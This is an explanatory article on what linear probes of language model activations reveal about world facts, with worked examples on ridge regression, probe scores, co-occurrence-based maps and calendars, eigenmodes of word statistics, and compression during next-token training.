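# What a linear probe's partial recovery of world facts from language model activations does and does not show

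## What a linear probe is and what its score measures

A linear probe is a small formula that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a neural network. A researcher collects those numbers for many inputs whose facts are known, fits a weighted sum of the numbers to the facts, and checks how well the sum predicts the same kind of fact for new inputs. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which applied it to networks that classify images. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the technique, that two groups had done something similar in 2015 with lists of numbers for single words.

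Researchers have since used probes to look for facts about the world in language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. These facts include where a city lies, when a person died, and what a beaker in a story now holds. The probes often succeed in part, scoring clearly above a baseline (a score that can be reached without the thing being tested) but clearly below perfect. People disagree about whether such partial recovery reflects a model of the world, a record of which words go together, or what the probe itself learned.

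### Activations and world states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list. Part of what it adds comes from the lists of other tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and part comes from transforming the list on its own, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Meta's Llama-2 models, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

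A place name rarely fits into one token. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that in Pythia, another family of open models, 97% of the names in a large set of places and historical figures took more than one token, with a median of three. In these models, a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can't combine all the pieces of a name until the last one. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), the best-known study of places and dates, therefore used the activation at the last token of each name.

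The world state is the set of facts that a text is about. Some of these facts are fixed, such as Lagos's latitude of about 6.5 degrees north. Others change as the text goes on. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses texts that first declare what each of several beakers contains and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix. Suppose the first beaker starts with two units of green liquid and somebody pours out both. The beaker is now empty, but this isn't stated in the text, so a reader has to infer it from the declaration and the instruction. In the paper, a "situation" is a complete specification of every entity's properties and relations, which here means the contents of all the beakers at one moment.

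A model's training text may have included the latitude of Lagos, or many hints of it, so a probe for latitude mainly tests what the model retained from training. The story about the beaker is new, so the beaker's contents could not have been in the training text, and a probe for them tests what the model computes from the story.

### The formula, with four cities

The probe itself is one line:

prediction = Wh + b

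Here h is the activation, W holds the weights and b is a constant. W has one row for each number the probe predicts, so predicting both latitude and longitude takes two rows. The researcher fits the probe by adjusting only W and b, and the language model stays frozen.

For numerical facts the usual fitting method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

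Σ(y − Wh − b)² + λ‖W‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors over the labelled examples, where y is the true value. The second adds up the squared weights and multiplies the total by a penalty λ, which helps keep the probe from relying heavily on accidental patterns among thousands of numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark, like Barenholtz, choose λ by leaving out one training example at a time and picking the value that gives the best predictions for the left-out examples.

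For categories, such as the colour of a liquid, the probe computes one score per category. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The probe is fitted to give the right category a high probability. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a 2026 study that predicts from activations whether a model will answer correctly, still uses different methods for numbers and categories. It uses ridge regression when the target is a success rate and logistic regression, the two-category version of softmax, when the target is yes or no.

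A small example can be worked by hand. It uses four cities, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees, and gives each city an invented activation of two numbers.

| City | Activation (h₁, h₂) | True latitude | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (1, 1) | 60 | 54 | 39 |
| Cairo | (1, −1) | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Lagos | (−1, 1) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Quito | (−1, −1) | 0 | −6 | 9 |

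The activations are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The constant b is the average latitude, 24. The weight on h₁ is the sum of each latitude multiplied by the city's h₁, divided by four: (60 + 30 − 6 − 0) / 4 = 21. The same calculation for h₂ gives (60 − 30 + 6 − 0) / 4 = 9. The probe without a penalty is therefore 21h₁ + 9h₂ + 24, and its prediction for each city is off by six degrees. A penalty of λ = 4 raises the divisor from four to eight, which halves both weights and moves all the predictions towards the average. The prediction for Cairo becomes exactly right, but the errors for Oslo, Lagos and Quito grow, and the overall fit to the four cities gets worse. The penalty may still improve predictions for cities that were not used to fit the probe.

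The probe has to be judged on those other cities because it can memorise the ones it was fitted on. Suppose the researcher fits the probe again without Lagos and without a penalty. The probe has three adjustable numbers, so it can match the latitudes of the three remaining cities, Oslo, Cairo and Quito, exactly with 15h₁ + 15h₂ + 30. For Lagos, this formula gives 30, which is Cairo's latitude and 24 degrees too far north. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise far more examples, so researchers fit it on one part of their examples and report the score on the rest, the held-out items. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, further check how much the probe can do by itself.

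### Four ways of keeping score

For numbers the standard score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − prediction)² / Σ(y − average)²

In the example without a penalty, the squared errors add up to 144 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2,232, so R² is 0.94. With λ = 4, it drops to 0.70. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always gives the average scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score, according to the documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the widely used programming library scikit-learn. R² does not measure the share of right answers. The probe that scored 0.94 was about 670 kilometres off for every city, and it scored well because the four cities lie so far apart.

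Classification accuracy is the share of items for which the probe picks the right category. The accuracy expected by chance depends on how many categories there are and how evenly the items are spread among them. In a test with twelve emotions, Barenholtz gives 8.3% for a uniform guess and 11.2% for always naming the most frequent emotion, and the higher figure is the fairer baseline.

AUC, the "area under the curve", suits yes-or-no facts. *ROC Curves and AUC* defines it as the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so predictions can have a perfect AUC even when their values are inaccurate. If the question is whether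 a city lies outside the tropics, the shrunken predictions in the last column of the table rank Oslo and Cairo above Lagos and Quito, which gives an AUC of 1, although the same predictions had an R² of only 0.70 for latitude.

Exact match counts a group of facts as right only if the probe decodes every fact in it correctly. Li, Nye and Andreas report the share of entities and the share of whole situations that meet this standard. The whole-situation measure is much stricter. If a probe gets each of six beakers right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 18% of the time. A perfect score is 100% on both measures. There is no fixed chance score, because a guess that nothing has changed is right for every beaker the story leaves alone. Such a guess can do well on single beakers and still hardly ever get a whole situation right.

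None of these numbers means much alone. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what else could have reached that score.

For facts about the world, an important comparison is with a probe trained on static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that a program computes once for each word from a large body of text, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. Word2Vec and GloVe are two well-known collections. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so *sharp* has one list whether it describes a pain or a suit (Barenholtz's example). For a name of several words, researchers usually average the vectors of its parts. Whatever a probe recovers from static vectors was therefore available from co-occurrence, the appearance of words near one another, without a network processing the sentence.

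### Four claims that are easy to run together

It takes different evidence to show that information is present in a model's activations, that it is linearly readable, that training put it there, and that the model uses it. When a probe succeeds, it is easy to conclude all four at once.

Presence in the strict sense is a weak requirement, because it means only that some procedure, however complicated, could recover the fact. Anyone with an atlas can get the latitude from the word "Lagos" in the input, and the contents of the beaker follow from the opening declaration and the instructions. Later layers can't add information about the input; they can only keep, lose or rearrange it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the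 lion in time to run.

A fact is linearly readable if the activations are arranged so that a weighted sum is enough to recover it. Whether this holds can depend on how the researcher defines the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black pieces from white ones with an accuracy of 62 to 75%. With the same network and board, accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. A poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent.

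To show that training put the information there, one has to probe an untrained model too. Alain and Bengio did so with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, its random layers had already reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that even plain co-occurrence counts contain a rough linear model of some aspects of the world, including geography. A network that merely passes this structure along has not built it, and their formal criteria for a world model exclude such cases.

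A probe may read information that the model's later layers don't use. Barez and colleagues, for example, mention information "left over" from earlier processing. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and then measured how well it still predicted words. Removing a property that probes could read easily did not always do much damage. To establish that a model uses a property, researchers need this kind of intervention, in which they change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Recent work tends to respect this limit. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states this distinction in its title.

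A high raw score on held-out items is direct evidence that the information can be read linearly from the activations, and therefore that it is present in them. The score doesn't show whether training was responsible or whether the model uses the information. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the fact, which would weaken even the evidence for linear readability. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech. A probe for latitude might similarly depend on which country a place is in.

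### World models or word statistics

Few people in the dispute doubt that the probes work. Gurnee and Tegmark read their results on places and dates as evidence that language models learn something coherent that reflects the real world, rather than a huge collection of superficial statistics. They claim only to have found "basic ingredients of a world model" and grant that a map of this kind is not yet a model of how causes lead to effects. Li, Nye and Andreas argue from changing facts. When a character takes the key out of a chest, the chest becomes empty without any sentence saying so, and a probe that detects that the chest is empty has found more than a copy of the words. They offer this as an answer to the argument that a system trained on text alone cannot represent meaning.

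Barenholtz argues that word statistics could explain a probe's success. Texts about places in the same region use similar words for language, culture and weather, and texts about people from the same period also share vocabulary. A model that predicts words well will therefore give these places and people similar activations, so a probe could succeed even if nothing in the model works as a map or a timeline. Static word vectors, which stay the same in every context, account for about half of the variation in coordinates and years of death. Language models do better. Barenholtz argues that successful decoding alone cannot show whether they have world models, but does not claim that they lack them.

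The disagreement is partly about words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, because they meant different things by "world model". But people also disagree about whether the activations contain any information about the world that could not have come from which words appear together in text. For cities and dates, the answer depends first on how much geography and chronology a body of text contains before any language model is trained on it.

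## How maps and calendars come to be present in word statistics

Texts that mention Memphis are more likely to mention Nashville, which is in the same state, than Chicago. Writers don't have to state distances for this to happen, because places that are close together turn up in the same stories about floods, roads or football matches. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, write that "cities that are located together are debated together".

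Many of the traces are less direct. Barenholtz looked for words whose static vectors are most similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *centred*, western places to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue, and southern places to words such as *dengue*. For some words, this similarity correlated with latitude or longitude as highly as 0.45, although none of the words is a coordinate. A procedure that combines enough of these associations can recover a rough map.

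### Early maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan drew such maps for 50 large US cities without using geographic coordinates. They took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. Their method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts to 300 numbers per word. Words that occur in similar paragraphs get similar numbers, even if they never share a paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan then compared every pair of cities and used a second program to arrange the 50 names on a plane so that similar ones lay close together.

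The two axes of these maps correlated with real longitude and latitude at between 0.29 and 0.61, depending on the newspaper and the direction. A straight line therefore accounted for between 8 and 37% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on a sheet without borders. The students' average positions were more accurate, correlating with the real ones at about 0.8.

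Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so the method might have linked Memphis and Nashville only through the word *Tennessee*. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test using plain counts of how often two cities occur within a few words of each other in a trillion words of varied text. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. The compressed newspaper counts had done about as well with roughly 250,000 times less text, because they also included information about the words that appear near each city.

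Maps of this kind have no orientation. Swapping north and south would leave the similarities between the cities unchanged, so somebody who knows the real map has to orient the recovered one. The method also works for fictional places. Louwerse and Benesh, in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), found the layout of Middle Earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. The statistics reflect the geography that writers have in mind, which for real cities mostly matches the actual geography.

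In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) moved from maps to a method very close to a modern probe. They took Word2Vec vectors computed from 100 billion words of news, fitted logistic regressions to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and tested the regressions on held-out places. Latitude and longitude were the easiest numerical facts about countries to predict. The typical prediction was off by 7% of the length of a ranked list of countries, compared with 30% for a baseline that always predicts the average.

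For cities, the distances between predicted positions correlated with real distances at 0.88. The raw similarity of two cities' vectors correlated with distance much more weakly, at 0.45 in absolute value. A city's vector reflects its industries, language and football clubs as well as its location, and the labelled examples let the regression pick out the part that varies with location.

The regressions in this experiment did worse than the baseline on the numerical codes that the International Organization for Standardization gives to countries, which follow a roughly alphabetical order. They did well on telephone calling codes, which look just as arbitrary, because calling codes follow geography. Codes that begin with 2, for example, belong to Africa. Gupta and colleagues call recoverable facts "contextually supported", meaning that how people write about a place gives clues to the value.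 Texts about small tropical islands resemble one another wherever the islands are, and the system put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius lie.

### From word counts to coordinates

These experiments established that text contains geographic information, but they did not explain why a weighted sum is enough to recover it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation by deriving formulas for the word vectors from counts of word pairs.

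Take all pairs of words that occur within 16 words of each other in a large text, with closer pairs weighted more heavily. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of these pairs that consist of word i and word j, and let Pᵢ be the overall share of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* is a table with one row and one column per word, whose entries measure the departure from this chance level:

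M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as they would by chance, 0.67 when they appear together twice that often, and −2 when they never do. When the rate is moderately above or below chance, the entry is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), the pointwise mutual information, which linguists have used since around 1990. Karkada and colleagues computed M* for the 25,000 most frequent words of the English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words of text.

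A row of this table already describes a word, but with 25,000 entries it is far longer than a static word vector. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed that Word2Vec's training comes very close to a simple factorisation, which is a search for lists wᵢ that make this sum as small as possible:

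Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)²

The dot product wᵢ · wⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The aim is for the dot product of any two words to match their entry in the table.

The best solution uses the table's eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern, with one number per word, that keeps its shape when the table multiplies it. Multiplication only rescales the pattern, by a factor called the eigenvalue, and patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of what is in the table. If each word may have d numbers, the best choice is to keep the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. The number for word i in pattern m is then

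wᵢₘ = φᵢₘ √λₘ

where φᵢₘ is the word's value in the pattern and λₘ is the eigenvalue. Everything in the remaining patterns is lost. Training in the simplified version of Word2Vec even picks up such patterns one after another.

### Four seasons on a circle

A table for the four seasons is small enough to factorise by hand. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite season. These invented values depend only on how far apart two seasons are.

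| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

One eigenmode gives all four seasons the same value. Applying the table multiplies that value by the sum of a row, so the eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2. Another eigenmode is 1 for winter, −1 for summer and 0 for the other two. The winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the summer row gives −0.8, and the spring and autumn rows give 0 because the contributions from winter and summer cancel. The result is 0.8 times the original values, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The eigenmode that contrasts spring with autumn in the same way also has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The last eigenmode alternates between 1 and −1 around the year, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

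Scaling each pattern to unit length and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the word vectors, which are the columns of this table:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Winter against summer | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Spring against autumn | 0.8 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

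The constant mode is the same for every season, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average vector, as they usually do before plotting word vectors. The two modes with an eigenvalue of 0.8 then matter most. Plotting the seasons with these modes as horizontal and vertical coordinates puts them at four points on a circle, in calendar order, even though the input was only a list of similarities.

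Now suppose there is room for only the top three modes, so the alternating one is dropped. The similarities hardly change, from 0.5 to 0.55 for neighbouring seasons and from 0.2 to 0.15 for opposite ones, but a linear probe becomes less accurate. If the seasons are numbered from 1 for winter to 4 for autumn, the best predictions of a probe fitted without a penalty are 1.5 for winter and spring and 3.5 for summer and autumn. The probe gets the half of the year right but cannot separate the seasons within each half, so R² is 0.80. With the alternating mode restored, the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and R² is 1.

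Winter and spring are still at different points on the circle after the cut, so a more flexible probe could tell them apart. A weighted sum cannot number the seasons from the circle alone, because the numbers jump from 4 back to 1 at the end of the year and the circle has no such jump.

### Waves on rings, lines and maps

The seasons came out so neatly because their similarities depended only on distance. Karkada and colleagues make this the central assumption of their theory. Each word in a family, such as the months, has a position xᵢ in time or space, and

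Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C̃(distance between xᵢ and xⱼ)

where C̃ is some function of distance alone. January and March should then meet as often as June and August do, once one allows for how frequent each month is. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount changes nothing. In Wikipedia the months come close to it. Their excess co-occurrence falls off almost exponentially with the interval between them and varies little among pairs with the same interval. The same holds for years, after the researchers shift the curve by a constant.

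Their Proposition 1 covers words that are evenly spaced on a ring. In one dimension, with n words at positions between −1 and 1, the centred word vectors are

wᵢ = √(2/n) [√λ₁ cos(πxᵢ), √λ₁ sin(πxᵢ), √λ₂ cos(2πxᵢ), √λ₂ sin(2πxᵢ), …]

The first pair of numbers is a wave that goes round the ring once, the next pair goes round twice, and so on. The eigenvalue λₘ measures how strongly the curve of co-occurrence against distance contains a wave of that frequency. For the seasons, the first pair is the circle, and the alternating mode is the fastest wave that four points can carry. (A wave this fast has no separate sine and cosine, so it takes up one number instead of two.)

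Historical years do not form a ring, since 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. Proposition 3 deals with such a line, for an excess co-occurrence that falls off as e^(−distance/σ). If the years are closely spaced, and apart from constants that centre and rescale each wave, the vectors are

wᵢ = [a₁ sin(k₁xᵢ), a₂ cos(k₂xᵢ), a₃ sin(k₃xᵢ), …], with aₘ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₘ²))

The frequencies kₘ increase with each component, but they are no longer whole multiples of each other because the line has ends. Slower waves are stronger because kₘ is in the denominator.

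The slowest wave on a line rises over most of its length, so it is close to a straight timeline. If σ is 1, the excess co-occurrence of two dates half the timeline apart is 37% of its maximum. The formula then gives k₁ ≈ 2.03, and a probe that uses only this wave accounts for 95% of the variation in dates. A probe can therefore reach a high R² for dates using a single smooth trend through the vocabulary, with very little information about the order of neighbouring years.

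US states are unevenly spaced, so there is no formula for their eigenmodes. Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous states in which similarity depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its eigenmodes numerically. The strongest eigenmodes vary slowly across the country and look much like those of real word vectors.

### What survives when only the top modes remain

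Proposition 4 says how well a linear probe can recover a position from a limited number of modes. It applies to words on a ring, or on its equivalent in more dimensions, and assumes that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Let ε² be the squared error as a share of the total variation, so that R² = 1 − ε². With many words and the top r modes in D dimensions, some linear probe achieves

ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

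where V is 2 for a line and π for a plane. For large r, halving this bound takes twice as many modes on a line and four times as many on a map.

The proof also contains an exact formula. It gives these values for a probe that has to predict the number of a day in a year of 365 days:

| Sine and cosine pairs kept | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 66 days |
| 2 | 0.76 | 52 days |
| 3 | 0.83 | 44 days |
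| 5 | 0.89 | 35 days |
| 10 | 0.94 | 25 days |

Each added pair makes the estimated date more accurate, but by less than the pair before it. Much of the remaining error is around New Year, where the day number jumps. The values in the table are for the best possible fit to noiseless vectors. In that case, a wave's strength does not matter as long as the vectors include it, because the probe can multiply a weak wave by a large weight. Real vectors contain noise, and a ridge penalty discourages large weights, so in practice the weak, fast waves contribute less than they do in the table.

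Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on Wikipedia vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted an unpenalized probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others. As they added modes, the error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. When the number of modes reached 60, matching the number of fitted years, the probe fit those years almost perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. A ridge penalty removed this peak. The vectors also had kinks around the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has very many articles, because the timeline in the vectors is distorted where writers pay more attention to some years than to others.

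Counting word pairs and compressing the counts is therefore enough to produce partial recovery, although no step measures a distance on a map or works out which of two events came first. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) similarly argues that human cognitive maps need no dedicated spatial system. The recovered information is still about the world. The names of the months co-occur in the pattern they do because events in real years follow one another, and Karkada and colleagues write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone.

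Coarse information also comes first when the facts form a tree instead of a map. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the theory to categories, assuming that words closer in a tree of concepts co-occur more often. In their example, an early mode separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in Word2Vec vectors and in Google's language model Gemma. Places have coordinates but also belong to regions, countries and continents, so both versions of the theory suggest that a probe will find the right part of the world more easily than the right town.

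The circle of months depends on compression. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress a record of which words occur in a passage into fewer numbers and then restore it. In a network that had 1,000 numbers for 10,000 words, the months formed a circle, with *Christmas* near December. In an artificial test with twelve features in a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six numbers. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, and the circle disappeared although the network stored the data almost perfectly. A circle can therefore be a sign that a network had too few numbers to give each feature its own direction.

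### Removing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from sentences that mention two months. They set every month-to-month entry of M* to zero, the value for chance, and left the rest of the table unchanged. This differs slightly from their own description of the test, which is that they removed all sentences in which two months co-occur. They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the original month-to-month entries.

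The explanation is that many other words have a season. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* shows the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a peak tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is a bump that is highest at 0. Suppose that the season is all that links two words, so that at any given time of year they occur independently. Averaging over the year then gives

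P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K̃(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K̃ measures how much the two bumps overlap. The joint probability depends only on the interval between the peaks, so the translation symmetry that the theory first had to assume now follows from the hidden variable.

The circle is therefore also hard to destroy. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas pairs of months fill only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Erasing those entries barely changes the strongest modes, and the months keep the positions they get from *ski*, *beach* and other seasonal words. This also depends on compression, because in the idealised theory, vectors with as many numbers as there are words would reproduce the whole table, including the erased entries.

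A test on a smaller table supports this account. Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again set the month-to-month entries to zero, and recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, they could not recover the order. They had chosen the seasonal words by their relation to the months' vectors, which made a good result more likely. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error as more were added, but more slowly.

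Work on analogies supports the same conclusion. In a 2020 experiment that Karkada and colleagues cite, Chiang and colleagues removed all sentences that contained both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*, and the vectors still completed the analogy. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski et al., 2025) explains this with hidden attributes that are either present or absent, whereas the theory for months uses a continuous attribute.

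Evidence from maps is less favourable. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional models of word meaning could reproduce a map only if city names occurred together in the text, although a model that stores individual instances did not need this. This is compatible with the finding about months if indirect evidence works only where enough other words carry the same signal. Many seasonal words carry information about months, but a city in a small or artificially controlled body of text may have no equivalent vocabulary.

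### How far the theory reaches into language models

The proofs are about static word vectors, so Karkada and colleagues also checked whether the same shapes occur in language models. They collected activations from the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 2B for short prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The months formed a circle and the years an open, rippled curve, as predicted from Wikipedia counts. The strongest modes for US states varied slowly across the map, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

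The theory gets the frequencies of the waves and their relative strengths about right, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that it assumes M* has no negative eigenvalues, when the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. For the states, the researchers chose the two constants of their distance formula by eye, though they report that the modes hardly depend on the choice.

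Some of the researchers' findings in Gemma came from how the model splits text into tokens. It reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations, which a theory of smooth timelines does not predict. For the states, the strongest mode mainly separated two-token names, such as *New York*, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The remaining match is good evidence that pair statistics can account for the overall geometry, but weaker evidence that they are its only source, since a model that had formed a map in some other way would also show slow variation across the country.

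Pair statistics cannot describe how a model uses context to settle a word's meaning. A static vector for *May* mixes the month with the verb, which pulls it off the circle of months, and Karkada and colleagues had to exclude it when they computed the axes for their plots. The same distortion appeared in Gemma when the input was the word alone, but it faded from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. Pair statistics also cannot capture how the contents of a beaker change through a story, because that depends on the order of events.

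The simplest pair statistics also don't explain why coordinates can be recovered better from language models than from averaged word vectors. Language models learn by predicting the next token, not by factorising a table of pair statistics. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends a similar analysis to simplified models of next-token training, and concepts again appear as the main components of the statistics. There is no comparable proof for a full language model.

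## What training by next-word prediction keeps and discards

Since there is no proof for full language models, their training objective is the best guide to what they retain. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Facts about the world help with this only if they make text more predictable.

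### Shorter codes for predictable text

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 connects prediction with compression. If a predictor gives a token the probability p, an ideal code based on that predictor uses −log₂ p bits for it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8 take two and three bits, so a text of these three tokens takes six. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses this sum to track what a model has learned of an artificial language. The usual training loss is the average number of bits per token, apart from the base of the logarithm, so training shortens the code for the training text. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues showed that language models are strong general-purpose compressors.

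Suppose the training text contains the sentence "In January, Oslo lay under deep snow." A model with no information about Oslo might give *snow* a probability of 1/64, for a loss of six bits. If the weights record roughly how far north Oslo lies, the probability might be 1/4, for a loss of two bits. Recording a latitude to the nearest degree takes about 7.5 bits, because there are 181 possible values. Knowing the latitude reduces the loss by four bits per sentence, so the total reduction exceeds the 7.5 bits after two such sentences and reaches 4,000 bits after a thousand. A single bit for "cold winters" might reduce the loss almost as much. These numbers are invented, and the model also needs a way to predict snow from latitude, though it can use the same one for every city.

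### The corpus in the weights and the input in the activations

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of language models as lossy compression, which keeps what matters for a purpose and drops the rest. An MP3 file, for example, omits frequencies that people usually cannot hear. In language models, "compression" can refer to two processes. Training compresses the corpus into the weights once, and the finished model may also compress each input into activations.

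The one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on four trillion tokens, about 4,000 for every weight. It cannot store all that text word for word, so training favors regularities that help predict many sentences over details that help predict only one.

In principle, one activation could hold an entire passage of 512 tokens. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits, while 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take up only about 8,000. Whether the activation drops any of the passage therefore depends on training, not on space.

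A probe for the latitude of Lagos mainly tests how the model compressed its training corpus, while a probe for the contents of a beaker described in the prompt tests how the model compressed that prompt.

### The information bottleneck

In 2000 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek gave a formula for ideal lossy compression, the information bottleneck. It uses mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains with smoke and fire: anybody who knows whether there is smoke is less uncertain about whether there is fire. Formally,

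I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the entropy of X, its average surprise in bits, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero.

For a language model, let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows, and Z the activation. The ideal Z makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

The score falls by one point for each bit Z keeps about the past and rises by β points for each bit Z provides about the future. If β is close to zero, Z should keep nothing. If β is very large, Z should keep everything in the past that helps predict the future and still drop the rest.

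Consider a source whose texts all begin by describing a town, as in "a coastal town founded by a queen". The town is either coastal or inland, and its founder was either a king or a queen. All four combinations are equally common, so the opening reveals two bits. The rest of the text is about fish if the town is coastal and about wheat if it is inland, and it never depends on the founder. With β = 2, the possible choices for Z score as follows:

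| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) − 2I(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Founder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For any β above 1, the activation that keeps only the location has the lowest value, so it is the best choice. Probes on this activation reach 100% accuracy for the location but only 50%, which is chance, for the founder, even though the text stated the founder explicitly.

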